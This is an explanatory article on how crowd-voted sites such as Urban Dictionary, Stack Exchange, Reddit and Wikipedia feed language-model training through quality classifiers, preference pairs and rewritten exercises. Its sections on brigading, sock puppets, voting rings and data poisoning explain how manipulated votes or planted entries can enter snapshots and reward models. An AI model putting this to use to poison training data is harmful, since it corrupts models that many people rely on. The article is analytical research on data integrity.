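# Crowd-voted reference sites as AI training data, and how coordinated voting and editing can corrupt them

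## What are crowd-voted reference sites, and how do they decide what readers see?

A crowd-voted reference site is a website where users write the entries or answers and other users decide which of them readers see. On most of these sites users decide by voting, but on wikis, where readers can change the page itself, they decide by editing and reverting (restoring an earlier version). People use these sites to look up slang words or the cause of a software error, and the companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) collect the same pages as training text. The discussion site Reddit alone holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, as Fischer reported in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (2026), and has made data deals with Google and OpenAI.

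Most of the voting sites rely on a net score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. The score is easy to read, but it leaves out how many people voted and how much they disagreed. An answer with 12 upvotes and 2 downvotes has a net score of 10, and so does an answer with 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes. A page sorted by net score places the two side by side, even though most voters liked the first and the second split its voters almost evenly.

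### Urban Dictionary: a definition

Urban Dictionary is a slang dictionary that Aaron Peckham started in 1999 as a college student. Anyone with a login can submit a definition, and staff rules apply before the site publishes it with a date and the author's handle. According to *Choose the content tiers your ads run on*, Urban Dictionary's page for advertisers, those rules cover attacks on private individuals, hate and threats against groups, content that endangers safety, and spam, nonsense or low-quality submissions. The page lists no requirement for evidence that anyone uses the word.

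Once live, the definition appears alongside any others for the same word. Readers vote each one up or down, the counts appear beside it, and the votes set the order on the page. In *Emo, Love, and God*, a study of the dictionary's content, Nguyen, McGillivray and Yasseri (2017) found little or no guidance on what makes a good definition, so voters apply their own idea of what such a dictionary should be.

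Urban Dictionary also used to admit definitions by vote. VICE's *How Urban Dictionary Became a Cesspool for Racists and Misogynists* describes a system in which any visitor could act as an "editor" and vote to add a submission, keep it out or abstain. Five votes in favour were enough, yet the volunteers rejected about two thirds of submissions. Know Your Meme's *Urban Dictionary* says that editors had ten guidelines, that the site received about 2,000 submissions a day and that contributors did not need an account. The same page can therefore show definitions from 2012 and 2026 that were admitted under quite different rules.

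Newcomers to Urban Dictionary now face few obstacles to voting beyond logging in and passing an anti-bot check. The site introduced the check when it restored voting in 2025, after suspending it earlier that year (Urban Dictionary, 2025). The company says the check proves that each vote comes from a human, and it mentions no minimum record of contributions.

### Stack Exchange: an answer

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. The network deliberately makes a newcomer's votes and edits count for less than a veteran's. On most questions, though, a newcomer can post an answer without prior approval. Other users then vote on it, and according to Stack Overflow's help pages, "good content rises to the top" while incorrect content sinks.

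The votes have another effect. They add to or subtract from the author's reputation, a running total of points that unlocks powers over other people's posts. An older list on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing itself, gives these thresholds for an established site:

| Reputation | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 10 | Answer a "protected" question; post more than two links |
| 15 | Vote up |
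| 50 | Comment on any post |
| 125 | Vote down |
| 1,000 | See a post's upvotes and downvotes separately |
| 2,000 | Edit other people's posts without review |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen a question |
| 20,000 | Vote to delete answers with a negative score |

Most readers, then, see only the net score and cannot tell a popular answer from a disputed one.

In late 2025 Stack Overflow (2025) opened "free votes" to all users, so that people below the 15-point and 125-point thresholds could vote. The allowance was five a week, according to a copy of the site's help page from the trial period. The company also made it easier to comment, on the grounds that beginners find it hard to earn reputation, according to Stack Overflow's *Community products roadmap update November 2025* (2025).

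Separately from the votes, one answer can be marked with a tick as the accepted answer, in practice only by the person who asked the question. According to Meta Stack Exchange, the asker must wait 15 minutes after posting the question, may move the tick to another answer at any time, and earns 2 points for accepting someone else's answer, whose author earns 15. Voting up used to require 15 points, so a single friendly asker could give a new account the right to vote up by accepting its answer.

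The asker's tick means that an answer "worked for them personally", according to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*. Many askers never return to move it when a better answer arrives, so the ticked answer may not be the best one. Most Stack Exchange sites still put the accepted answer at the top of the page. Stack Overflow stopped doing this in 2021, and Stack Exchange's *Questions tagged [accepted-answer]* shows other sites in the network debating whether to do the same. If the asker ticked an answer with a net score of 4 and a later answer has reached 31, a site that pins accepted answers shows the ticked answer first, while Stack Overflow starts with the higher-scoring one.

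Stack Overflow is now largely an archive. Its users asked 1,304 new questions in July 2026, down from about 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), a Chinese report based on the site's public query tool. More than 24 million older questions remain. In February 2026, after years of closing questions that had no single right answer, Stack Overflow (2026) let all users post open-ended ones. When a question is a matter of taste, a high score can only mean that voters agreed.

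### Reddit: a post

Reddit consists of many discussion boards, called subreddits, on subjects from plumbing to particular video games. People often use old threads as reference material, such as to find out which dishwashers last. Only logged-in users can comment or vote. A post normally appears as soon as its author submits it. Readers can then vote it up or down, the volunteer moderators who run each subreddit can remove it, and Reddit's employees enforce a site-wide policy.

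On Reddit, moderators remove most of the content that is taken down. In a filing with the state of California for the third quarter of 2023, Reddit counted about 2.1 million items that users, staff or software had flagged as possibly hateful. Moderators and AutoModerator, a filter they configure, removed about 559,000 of them, while Reddit's staff and automation removed about 299,000. Reddit publishes posts before reviewing them, and the filing reports that some 36 million users viewed content that broke the hate policy before it was removed.

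What moderators remove varies by subreddit because community leaders have "enormous leeway" in choosing their rules, according to *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025). Limits on newcomers vary for the same reason. Some subreddits require a small amount of karma, the score that a user or post accumulates, before a user may post or comment, according to wikiHow's *Complete guide to getting karma on Reddit*. Android Authority explains that a user's karma only roughly matches their upvotes and downvotes, since Reddit calculates it with its own formula.

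Position on Reddit has never depended on net score alone. The ranking code that the company published until 2017 gave a post with a positive score a "hot" value of

log₁₀(net score) + (posting time in seconds ÷ 45,000).

Because of the logarithm, a rise in net score from 1 to 10 lifted a post as much as a rise from 10 to 100. Either rise had the same effect as submitting the post 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later. A handful of votes in the first minutes could therefore lift a post as much as dozens of later votes. Reddit has since moved further from a shared ranking. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed* (2026), Reddit announced a "For You" feed in October 2026 that mixes posts from a user's subscribed communities with algorithmic recommendations, and it had already said that it would retire r/all, the page of posts popular across the site. Two people may now see different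 posts at the top of the home page, though each post's net score is the same for both.

### Wikipedia: an edit

Wikipedia has no upvotes and no scores. It belongs here because its users still decide, collectively and without an editor-in-chief, which text readers find.

Anyone can add a sentence to most existing articles on the English-language Wikipedia, with or without an account, and the sentence goes live immediately. Other volunteers may notice the edit on a public list of recent changes or on a personal watchlist of articles they follow. Automated programs also scan for obvious vandalism. A volunteer or a program can revert the edit within seconds, or someone may reword the sentence or ask for a source. If the sentence is still there after fifty further edits, a number of people have had the chance to delete it and have chosen not to.

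That persistence serves the same purpose as a net score on other sites. But a revert removes the text altogether, while a downvote on Stack Overflow only subtracts one from a total, so one determined editor can outweigh many contented readers. Wikipedia limits this by barring an editor from reverting more than three times on the same page in 24 hours, and by sending disputes to the article's discussion page. Persistence also means little when nobody is checking the text. A false sentence that lasts a week in an article on a head of state has survived scrutiny, but one in an article on a minor nineteenth-century bridge may last because no reader knew it was wrong.

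Wikipedia limits what newcomers can do, especially on pages that attract trouble. An account must normally be four days old and have made ten edits before its owner can create an article directly or change a "semi-protected" page. The most disputed subjects require 30 days and 500 edits. Volunteers also review new articles, and Wikipedia asks search engines to leave unreviewed ones out of their results for up to 90 days.

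Wiktionary, Wikipedia's sister dictionary, is also written by volunteers, but it has stricter written rules than Urban Dictionary about what can stay. Nguyen and colleagues note that it requires evidence that a word is in reasonably wide use, gives every entry a discussion page, and removes headwords that break its guidelines. An invented word with three upvotes could stay on Urban Dictionary, but it would be removed from Wiktionary if anyone noticed it.

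### How the text reaches a language model

Model builders usually work from a snapshot, a dated copy of a whole site. The snapshot keeps whatever was on each page when the copy was made, including any vandalism that an editor removed an hour later.

The first and largest stage of making a model is pretraining. The model processes a very large body of text piece by piece, predicting what comes next at each point. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Repeated over trillions of words, this gives the model its grammar and much of its factual knowledge. Builders select which pages to include, and many use a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by their resemblance to chosen good examples. Midtraining is a shorter, later stage that works the same way on a smaller, more selective set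 of text.

At a later stage, the builders train the model to give answers that people prefer. They start with preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question, with one marked as better. They use many of these pairs to train a reward model to give the better answer a higher score, then adjust the language model so that its own answers score highly. A Stack Exchange page with two answers whose vote scores are 31 and 4 already contains a preference pair, and nobody has to pay an annotator to produce it.

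Unlike these stages, retrieval does not change the model. Software fetches a page when someone asks a question and gives it to the model as extra reading. Urban Dictionary began offering this in June 2026 through a connector that lets an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT look up an unfamiliar word instead of guessing. If the site deletes a false entry, a live lookup no longer finds it, but a model trained on last year's snapshot may go on repeating it until its makers train a new one. AI systems can also contribute content. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) reported that Stack Overflow launched a test version of a service in June 2026 in which AI coding agents both read from a shared store of solutions and write to it, with human reputation as the safeguard.

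### Three different problems

Manipulated votes can distort the order and scores of posts even when every word on the page is accurate. Brigading is coordinated voting, posting or editing by a group to change what a site shows, as when members of one subreddit downvote a post in another to bury it. A sock puppet is an extra account that someone runs to look like several people. A voting ring is a set of accounts that repeatedly vote for one another or for the same items. The accounts may be sock puppets or the real accounts of cooperating friends. Reddit's content policy prohibits vote manipulation and interference with other communities.

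Fabricated entries need no votes. A hoax article on Wikipedia or an invented word on Urban Dictionary enters a snapshot if it is on the site when someone copies it. This is called data poisoning if the author's aim is to change what a trained model does. The term also covers planting false labels, such as votes that end up in preference pairs. A teenager who invents a word as a joke has no such aim, but the program that collects the text may not distinguish it from deliberate poisoning.

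Even when everyone votes honestly, the voters may not represent the general public. VICE described Urban Dictionary's audience as mostly male and between 15 and 24 years old. If those readers vote up the definition of "woman" that they find funniest, they break no rule, and an anti-bot check would pass their votes because each comes from a real person.

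## Where do votes and edits enter the making of a language model?

A vote can influence a language model even if the text being voted on never enters its training data. Builders have used votes to choose which web pages to collect, to train classifiers to recognize good pages, and to mark one answer as better than another. They have also used other models to rewrite forum threads and wiki articles as exercises, and have repeated trusted sources such as Wikipedia several times during training. The rules for these practices vary widely in how many votes they require and how much text those votes affect.

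### Votes as an entry ticket

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on WebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit posts with a net score of at least 3. It used the score as a proxy for quality because nobody had time to judge the pages by hand. OpenAI never released the collection, but independent researchers reproduced the method. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a larger successor called OpenWebText2. According to its web page, it covers Reddit posts from 2005 to April 2020 and contains 17,103,059 documents, or about 66 gigabytes of text.

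OpenWebText2 adds together the scores of all Reddit posts that link to the same page, so two posts with scores of 1 and 2 are enough to admit it. Above the threshold, the score has no further effect. EleutherAI removed duplicate addresses, so a page enters once whether its posts total 3 or 30,000. Reddit users also vote on the post rather than the linked page, so a witty title can get a dull article admitted.

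Builders have mostly stopped using this rule because Reddit links supply too little text. They now usually start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. One public pool drawn from it holds about 200 billion documents, roughly 12,000 times as many as OpenWebText2.

### Votes as examples for a quality classifier

Nobody has voted on most of those 200 billion documents, so builders train a quality classifier to estimate how closely each one resembles text that people have approved. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, using WebText among its examples of good text. Reddit votes therefore began to influence the selection of pages that had never been posted on Reddit.

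Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, published an exact recipe. They trained their classifier on 400,000 examples, half labelled good and half labelled bad. Of the good examples, 100,000 were synthetic instructions with responses, taken from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5. The other 100,000 came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5 for short), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. A thread qualified if it met three conditions:

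- the question had a net score of at least 0;
- the best comment had a net score of at least 5;
- the thread had at least three comments.

The researchers took the question and the top-scoring comment from each thread, choosing the longest comment if several tied. The 200,000 examples labeled "bad" were in practice ordinary web pages, chosen at random from pages that had passed some basic cleaning. No one had judged them to be bad.

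The classifier is a small program called fastText. It uses the single words and pairs of neighbouring words on a page to estimate the probability that the page belongs with the good examples. It cannot check facts, so it gives higher estimates to pages phrased like explanations and instructions, whether or not they are true. The researchers ranked the pages by this estimate and kept the top 10%.

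To compare different sets of good examples, the researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the pages each version of the classifier selected. They tested the models on CORE, a set of 22 tasks scored so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy.

| Good examples given to the classifier | Pages kept | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and ELI5 answers | Top 10% | 41.0 |
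| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | Top 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | Top 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | Top 10% | 34.7 |
| Instructions and ELI5 answers | Top 15% | 39.8 |
| Instructions and ELI5 answers | Top 20% | 38.7 |

The pages selected by Reddit votes under the older rule made the worst set of examples, and the mixture containing Reddit's top-scoring explanations made the best. The experiment does not show whether votes on answers identify quality better than votes on links, because it tested the ELI5 answers only together with the synthetic instructions and included no classifier trained on ELI5 answers picked without regard to their scores. The gain may come from the question-and-answer format, with the votes adding little. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between training runs.

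They also tried another signal of popularity, how central a website is in the network of links between sites. They divided the web pages into five groups by this measure, and none of the groups produced a better model than a random sample of all five.

Later projects reused both the classifier and the pages it selected. Li and colleagues list three that built on their benchmark or methods: Nemotron-CC, Olmo 2 and WebOrganizer. Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from the chipmaker Nvidia, combines the classifier's scores with those of other classifiers. Olmo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took most of its pretraining text from the pages the classifier kept. For Olmo 3, released in 2025, the institute trained a new classifier but again used OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 as good examples, along with two collections of chatbot conversations.

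Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, describe the original as a strong scorer "widely used" for filtering Common Crawl. They also found that the pages it kept contained too little text about programming, and that models trained on them did worse at code than models trained on a deliberately varied selection.

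#### How far 100,000 threads can reach

A rough calculation shows how much text these examples help to filter. Suppose 10 billion pages remain after a builder removes spam and duplicates, close to the 9.7 billion that Olmo 3's builders had at that point. A classifier that keeps the top 10% accepts 1 billion pages and rejects 9 billion. If 100,000 Reddit threads make up half of its good examples, the classifier accepts 10,000 pages and rejects 90,000 for every thread.

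If each chosen answer had only the minimum score of 5, the answers would have a combined net score of 500,000, or one net vote for every 20,000 pages that the classifier scored.

Still, a single thread has little influence, because it is one of 200,000 good examples. A person who pushed one false answer to the top of r/ExplainLikeImFive would barely change the classifier, and would not make it favour the false claim, because it learns wording, not facts. But if users across the subreddit tend to vote for answers that open with an everyday comparison, that style appears in thousands of examples and can affect which of billions of pages are chosen.

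### Votes and reverts as preference pairs

Votes have a more direct effect when builders turn them into preference pairs. A reward model gives each answer a number, and the usual training method converts the gap between two numbers into a probability:

probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores A two points above B, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being better. Training then compares this estimate with the label and corrects the model. The correction is small if the label marks A as better, and more than seven times as large if it marks B. A wrong label on a pair the model already scores correctly therefore pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction, although millions of other pairs may offset this.

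#### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described an early large-scale use of such pairs in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Comparisons by paid raters are expensive, so Anthropic first trained its models on millions of free comparisons from public sites, then on much smaller sets made for a particular purpose.

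For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a score by this rule:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total received a score of −1, which implies that "upvotes" here means upvotes minus downvotes. Two answers to the same question with different scores were then sampled, and the higher-scoring one was labelled as better.

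Under this rule, an answer with 31 net votes scores 5, since log₂(32) is 5. An answer with 4 net votes scores 2, or 3 if the asker accepted it, so the answer with 31 votes ranks higher either way. When vote counts are closer, the asker's choice can decide which answer ranks higher. Without acceptance, answers with 5 to 10 net votes all score 3, so an answer with 5 and an answer with 10 do not form a pair. If the asker accepted the one with 5, it scores 4 and becomes the "better" answer, despite having half as many votes.

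This method produced 5.8 million training pairs. Reddit had a simpler rule. When two comments replied at the same point in a discussion, the one with more upvotes counted as better. Askell and colleagues removed comments from bots and used only subreddits that they believed had the highest quality. These included r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive, but also r/Showerthoughts, where people post passing observations. The Reddit data yielded 1.1 million pairs.

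Wikipedia supplied another 1.4 million pairs, based on edits instead of votes. The researchers searched the public edit history for changes that editors had described in comments as reverting "suspected vandalism". They took the affected section before and after each revert and labelled the restored version as better. One editor's decision can create such a label. If the editor mistook a correct but clumsy addition for vandalism, the pair trains the model to prefer the text without it.

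The researchers then discarded most of the information in the scores. They put the word "good" or "bad" in front of each text and trained the model to prefer the right label, rather than to rank one answer above another. An answer that won by a thousand votes and one that narrowly won were therefore both labelled "good". After further training on 500 pairs of purpose-made data, the model trained on labels was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one trained on rankings. With 5,000 pairs, it was about 2 points more accurate. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on a detailed ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently.

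When only 500 purpose-made pairs were available, the extra stage of training on public pairs significantly improved models with more than about 1 billion parameters on tests of summarising, common sense and ethical judgement. These tasks have little in common with a question about a Python error, so the models must have learned something fairly general from the votes and reverts.

#### Correcting for a head start

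Comparing scores favours early comments, which have more time to collect votes. Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit comment pairs released in 2023, therefore counts a comment as better only if it was posted later and still scored higher. If a comment from noon has 40 points and one from three o'clock has 60, the dataset includes the pair and labels the later comment as better. If the scores are reversed, it leaves the pair out, because the earlier comment may have won only through its head start. The rule doesn't filter out votes that friends or sock puppets cast for the later comment.

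#### Alibaba's 15 million pairs

The largest published use of forum votes comes from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange and used them to train reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They scored each answer by subtracting downvotes from upvotes, counting the asker's acceptance as one more upvote. Any two answers with different scores could form a pair.

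The researchers set no minimum vote margin between the two answers in a pair. To check whether narrow wins were too noisy to use, they sorted the pairs by margin and trained separate models on each group. Models trained on pairs separated by one or two votes did about as well overall as models trained on pairs separated by eleven or more, scoring worse on one benchmark and better on another. Builders who accept this result have little reason to discard close pairs, where one extra vote can decide which answer the model learns to prefer.

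Before choosing Stack Exchange, Wang and colleagues compared it with Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each site and measured how often it picked the better of two answers. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | Pairs from Stack Exchange | Pairs from Quora | Pairs from Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' choices between chatbot answers | 62.8 | 60.2 | 55.1 |
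| Questions with a known answer | 62.1 | 57.7 | 59.4 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 66.1 | 59.5 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 60.9 | 60.7 |

The last three rows are general benchmarks that test reward models on qualities such as helpfulness, reasoning and safety. Stack Exchange leads in every row. The model trained on Reddit votes predicted real users' choices only about five points better than a coin toss.

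The researchers attribute the gap to data quality, and a further test supports this explanation. They removed pairs that an existing reward model ranked differently from the voters. This improved results from the Quora data on every benchmark but made little difference to the Stack Exchange data, which suggests that the Stack Exchange votes contained fewer errors. Still, the three sites differ in subject, moderation and answer length as well as in how people vote, so the comparison shows that Stack Exchange pairs are more useful but not how much of that is due to the votes.

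The topic of the posts people voted on mattered surprisingly little. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did about as well as one trained on the whole network, scoring 83.3 on RewardBench and 75.0 on RM-Bench. Votes on proofs and equations can therefore shape how a model judges ordinary conversation.

With more pairs, the models steadily improved at spotting answers that contained planted errors or went off topic. The largest model also kept improving on questions with a known answer. None of the models improved at predicting people's subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, a model had learned that long answers tend to win, so it judged 82% of pairs correctly when the winning answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. More data gradually weakened this shortcut, but some of the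 human and AI judges in the tests still favoured length.

Alibaba then tried the votes in its own training process. The researchers trained two reward models on the same in-house preference data, but only one had first learned from the Stack Exchange pairs. They used each reward model to train a chatbot. In this training, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the chatbot becomes more likely to give the answers that scored above the group's average. On the company's internal tests, the chatbot whose reward model had learned from Stack Exchange votes rose from 56.6 to 64.5 in coding, from 73.5 to 78.1 in creative writing and from 60.1 to 62.4 in mathematics. Most Stack Exchange content comes from its programming and mathematics sites, so votes cast mainly on code and proofs helped to change the chatbot's creative writing.

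These votes may matter less for coding now than the results suggest. Wang and colleagues point out that builders can check many coding and mathematics answers automatically, by running the program or comparing the result with a known solution. They still consider reward models indispensable for subjective tasks, where no such check exists. But adding more forum votes did not help on those tasks.

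### Threads and articles rewritten as exercises

Developers also use language models to turn community text into exercises. Olmo 3's team did this on a large scale for the model's midtraining. They picked subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. They called the resulting dataset Reddit-to-Flashcards.

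The flashcards provided 5.9 billion of the roughly 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the midtraining mix. They made up a far larger share of the documents, 101 million of about 236 million, because they averaged fewer than 60 tokens each.

In a small trial, the Olmo team continued training an early version of the model on 10 billion tokens. One run used only ordinary web pages, and the other replaced half of them with multiple-choice flashcards made from Reddit. The flashcards raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 55.6% to 58.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 22.4% to 21.2%. Practice with multiple-choice questions would probably help on any multiple-choice exam, so the trial does not show how much knowledge the model gained from Reddit.

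Rewriting can also hide where a claim came from and how other users received it. For example, a popular comment in a thread might give the wrong boiling point for a solvent, and a reply might correct it. A flashcard made from only the post and the popular comment would present the wrong figure as the correct option and omit the correction. It would also lose the casual tone that might have led a reader to doubt the figure or a quality classifier to score the text lower. The rewriting model may detect the mistake, but its task is to write a question, not to check the claim.

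The Olmo team also had another language model write reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, and these made up 3% of the midtraining mix. A published breakdown of the data lists both the Reddit and Wikipedia exercises as synthetic, although volunteers on those sites wrote the source material.

### Trusted sources that models read more than once

A builder can also give a site more influence by repeating its text during training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its copy of Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, and on an expanded version of WebText, the collection chosen by Reddit scores, about 2.9 times. It used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. A sentence still on Wikipedia when OpenAI made its copy therefore appeared in training almost eight times as often as an average sentence from Common Crawl.

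If an editor removes a false sentence the day after the snapshot is taken, the model will still train on it three or four times, because training repeats the snapshot's text. Removing it two days earlier would have kept the site's copy out of training.

Other builders gave trusted sources a fixed share of the mix. The recipe for Meta's first Llama model, as Li and colleagues reproduced it, took 67% of the text from Common Crawl and 33% from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and the code-sharing site GitHub. Li and colleagues found that adding the sources in that 33% to three older collections of web pages raised the CORE score by between 1.4 and 2.2 points, but adding them to pages their own classifier had selected lowered it by 1.2 points. Adding reference sites may help little when a classifier has already filled the corpus with explanatory text.

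Olmo 3 fits that pattern. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up only 0.04% of its pretraining mix. The builders used about two thirds of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text they had, and instead repeated web pages that their classifier rated highly. Their copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023, more than two years before the model's release, so later corrections could reach the model only through other sources. Wikipedia played a larger part in midtraining, which included 3 billion tokens of exercises based on it, compared with 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in pretraining.

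### What the sites give away and what they sell

Much of this material was free to researchers. Askell and colleagues used a public download of Stack Exchange that includes votes and accepted answers, a third-party archive of Reddit called Pushshift, and Wikipedia's download of its complete edit history. Several sites now also sell access to their data, which can include votes.

Urban Dictionary makes the most explicit offer. According to its *Data Licensing*, customers can buy millions of definitions going back to 1999, each with its author, date, vote counts and community rank. The company also sells a live feed of new definitions, edits, votes and searches. It lists training and fine-tuning language models as a use, along with retrieval, academic research and trend tracking.

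A buyer could use those vote counts to make preference pairs, as Alibaba did with Stack Exchange. Each pair would contain two definitions of the same word instead of two answers to the same question, and the definition with the higher net score would be labeled "better". The reward model would then learn to favor what Urban Dictionary's voters enjoy, which may be a joke or an insult rather than an accurate definition. A more careful buyer could use the votes only to find disputed entries, or ignore them.

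Urban Dictionary also scores entries in 13 "brand-safety" categories for their suitability to appear beside advertising. A buyer could use these scores to remove offensive entries, but an invented word with a polite definition could pass all 13.

The company sells the historical collection to any number of buyers, but it offers exclusive rights to the live feed and early access to new entries. An exclusive buyer could train on recent definitions and votes before outside researchers could examine them. The company's offer is evidence that votes are for sale, but it lists no customers, so it doesn't show that any laboratory has trained on them.

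The larger sites have made the outlines of their agreements public. In 2024, Reddit announced deals that give Google and OpenAI access to its data interface, which delivers new posts and comments in a structured form. Stack Overflow announced agreements with the same two companies that year. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, sells companies fast, reliable bulk access through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Customers pay for delivery, since anyone may already copy the text for free. In January 2026, the foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers.

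A data deal does not show how the buyer uses the data. Google could use a Reddit thread for pretraining, for preference pairs or only for retrieval, and a manipulated score would have a lasting effect on a model only in the first two cases.

### What closed laboratories do not disclose

The exact rules in this section come mostly from open projects and from research papers that companies chose to publish. Such openness is unusual. In 2024 Li and colleagues observed that details about training sets were becoming rarer, even for models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The documentation for those models described the data only coarsely, if at all.

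For most leading commercial models, outsiders do not know which snapshots of Reddit, Stack Exchange or Wikipedia the builders used, or how many times the model trained on each one. They also do not know which examples of good text the quality classifier learned from, whether a minimum score applied, or whether any of the preference pairs came from public votes.

Even the companies' own papers do not always show whether a released model was trained on votes. Anthropic's 2021 experiments used research models that came before Claude, so they do not establish what the company uses today. Alibaba reported results for a version of its QwQ-32B model trained with Stack Exchange votes, but the public version may have been trained differently. If Stack Exchange's moderators discover a voting ring and cancel its votes, they can correct the scores on the site, but they cannot find out which models have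 already learned from the old scores.

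## What does a vote measure when nobody cheats?

Anyone who turns votes into preference pairs assumes that the higher-scoring entry is the better one. That assumption can be wrong even when nobody cheats. People may vote for a joke, follow the votes already on the page, or vote on something they have not opened. Researchers have measured all three habits and also checked high-scoring entries against outside standards, such as whether code is secure.

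### Definitions on Urban Dictionary

In July 2016 Nguyen and colleagues copied all of Urban Dictionary, which had 2,661,625 definitions of 1,620,438 words and phrases. Most words had a single definition, and many of those were nicknames or inventions that nobody uses, so a random sample would have contained little else. The researchers therefore grouped words by their number of definitions and drew up to 200 words from each group. For each word they took the two definitions with the highest net scores and one other at random, where the word had that many, for a total of 4,465 definitions.

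Three paid online workers read each definition and decided whether it described the word's meaning, expressed an opinion ("Possibly the best thing ever to be invented ever", for beer) or did both. For words with at least three definitions, the results were as follows:

| Definition | Meaning | Opinion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words, highest score | 85.2% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary words, random | 86.4% | 8.4% | 5.1% |
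| Names of people, places and so on, highest score | 48.1% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| Names of people, places and so on, random | 44.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% |

Voters barely distinguished between explaining a word and giving an opinion about it. Among names, entries that explained the meaning did slightly better, but the difference is not statistically significant. The workers found it hard to tell the two apart, and any two of them agreed only 69% of the time, so the study could have missed a weak preference.

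In this table, a clear definition counts as "meaning" even if its author had just made up the word, so the label does not imply that the definition is right. The study comes closest to testing accuracy with a question that asked workers whether they already knew the word in that sense. With names and opinions left out, they knew 20% of the top-scoring definitions and 14% of the random ones. So votes favour senses in wider use, but four out of five top-scoring definitions were still new to the workers who read them.

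Voting worked somewhat better against abuse. Nguyen and colleagues asked five workers per word to rank three definitions by offensiveness, from 1 (least) to 3 (most). The definitions with the best vote scores averaged 1.95, the runners-up 1.97 and the random ones 2.11. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a builder who keeps only top definitions will collect a little less abuse. The researchers nonetheless conclude that offensiveness plays only a small part in how people vote. The ranking is also relative, so if all three definitions of a word are insults, the mildest still gets a 1.

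Definitions with many upvotes also tended to have many downvotes, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to visibility. A net score therefore depends on both how much people like an entry and how many people saw it. If *n* people vote and a share *p* of them vote up, the net score is *n* × (2*p* − 1). A definition upvoted by 60% of 100 voters scores 20, while one upvoted by 55% of 1,000 voters scores 100. Anyone building preference pairs from net scores would label the second as better, although a smaller share of its voters liked it.

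### What one early vote does

Voters usually see an entry's score before they vote. To test whether this changes their votes, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly assigned the first vote on new comments at a news site similar to Reddit. They gave some comments one upvote and others one downvote, and left most alone for comparison. Without random assignment, a comment with a good early score might do well later simply because it was a good comment. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

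The next person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up. By the end, those comments scored 25% higher on average than untouched ones. Aral reported in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that they were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the mean score was 1.9. The artificial downvote had no lasting effect. It attracted further downvotes but even more upvotes, from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly.

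At least part of the effect of an early upvote came from people voting more favourably than they otherwise would have. The upvote might also have attracted voters who were already generous. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. They found little sign that the upvote changed the kind of people who voted.

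A 25% rise on a mean of 1.9 is about half a point, which would not matter to a dataset builder who used only large differences in score. It matters more in a dataset such as Alibaba's, which accepted pairs one vote apart. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed herding, but those on information technology, economics and general news did not. In 2013, Reddit partially addressed the problem by letting moderators temporarily hide the scores of new comments.

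### Voting without reading

Reddit's public data shows how many votes a post received but not what voters did before voting. For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recruited 309 Reddit users to install a browser extension that recorded their clicks and votes on the site for a year. These users voted on 41,540 posts, in 73% of cases without first opening the content or the comments. Almost a third of the voters opened the content or comments before fewer than a fifth of their votes.

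Users were also about four times as likely to click or vote on the first post in a list as on the tenth, so a post that gets ahead early keeps collecting votes from people who never scroll down to the posts below it.

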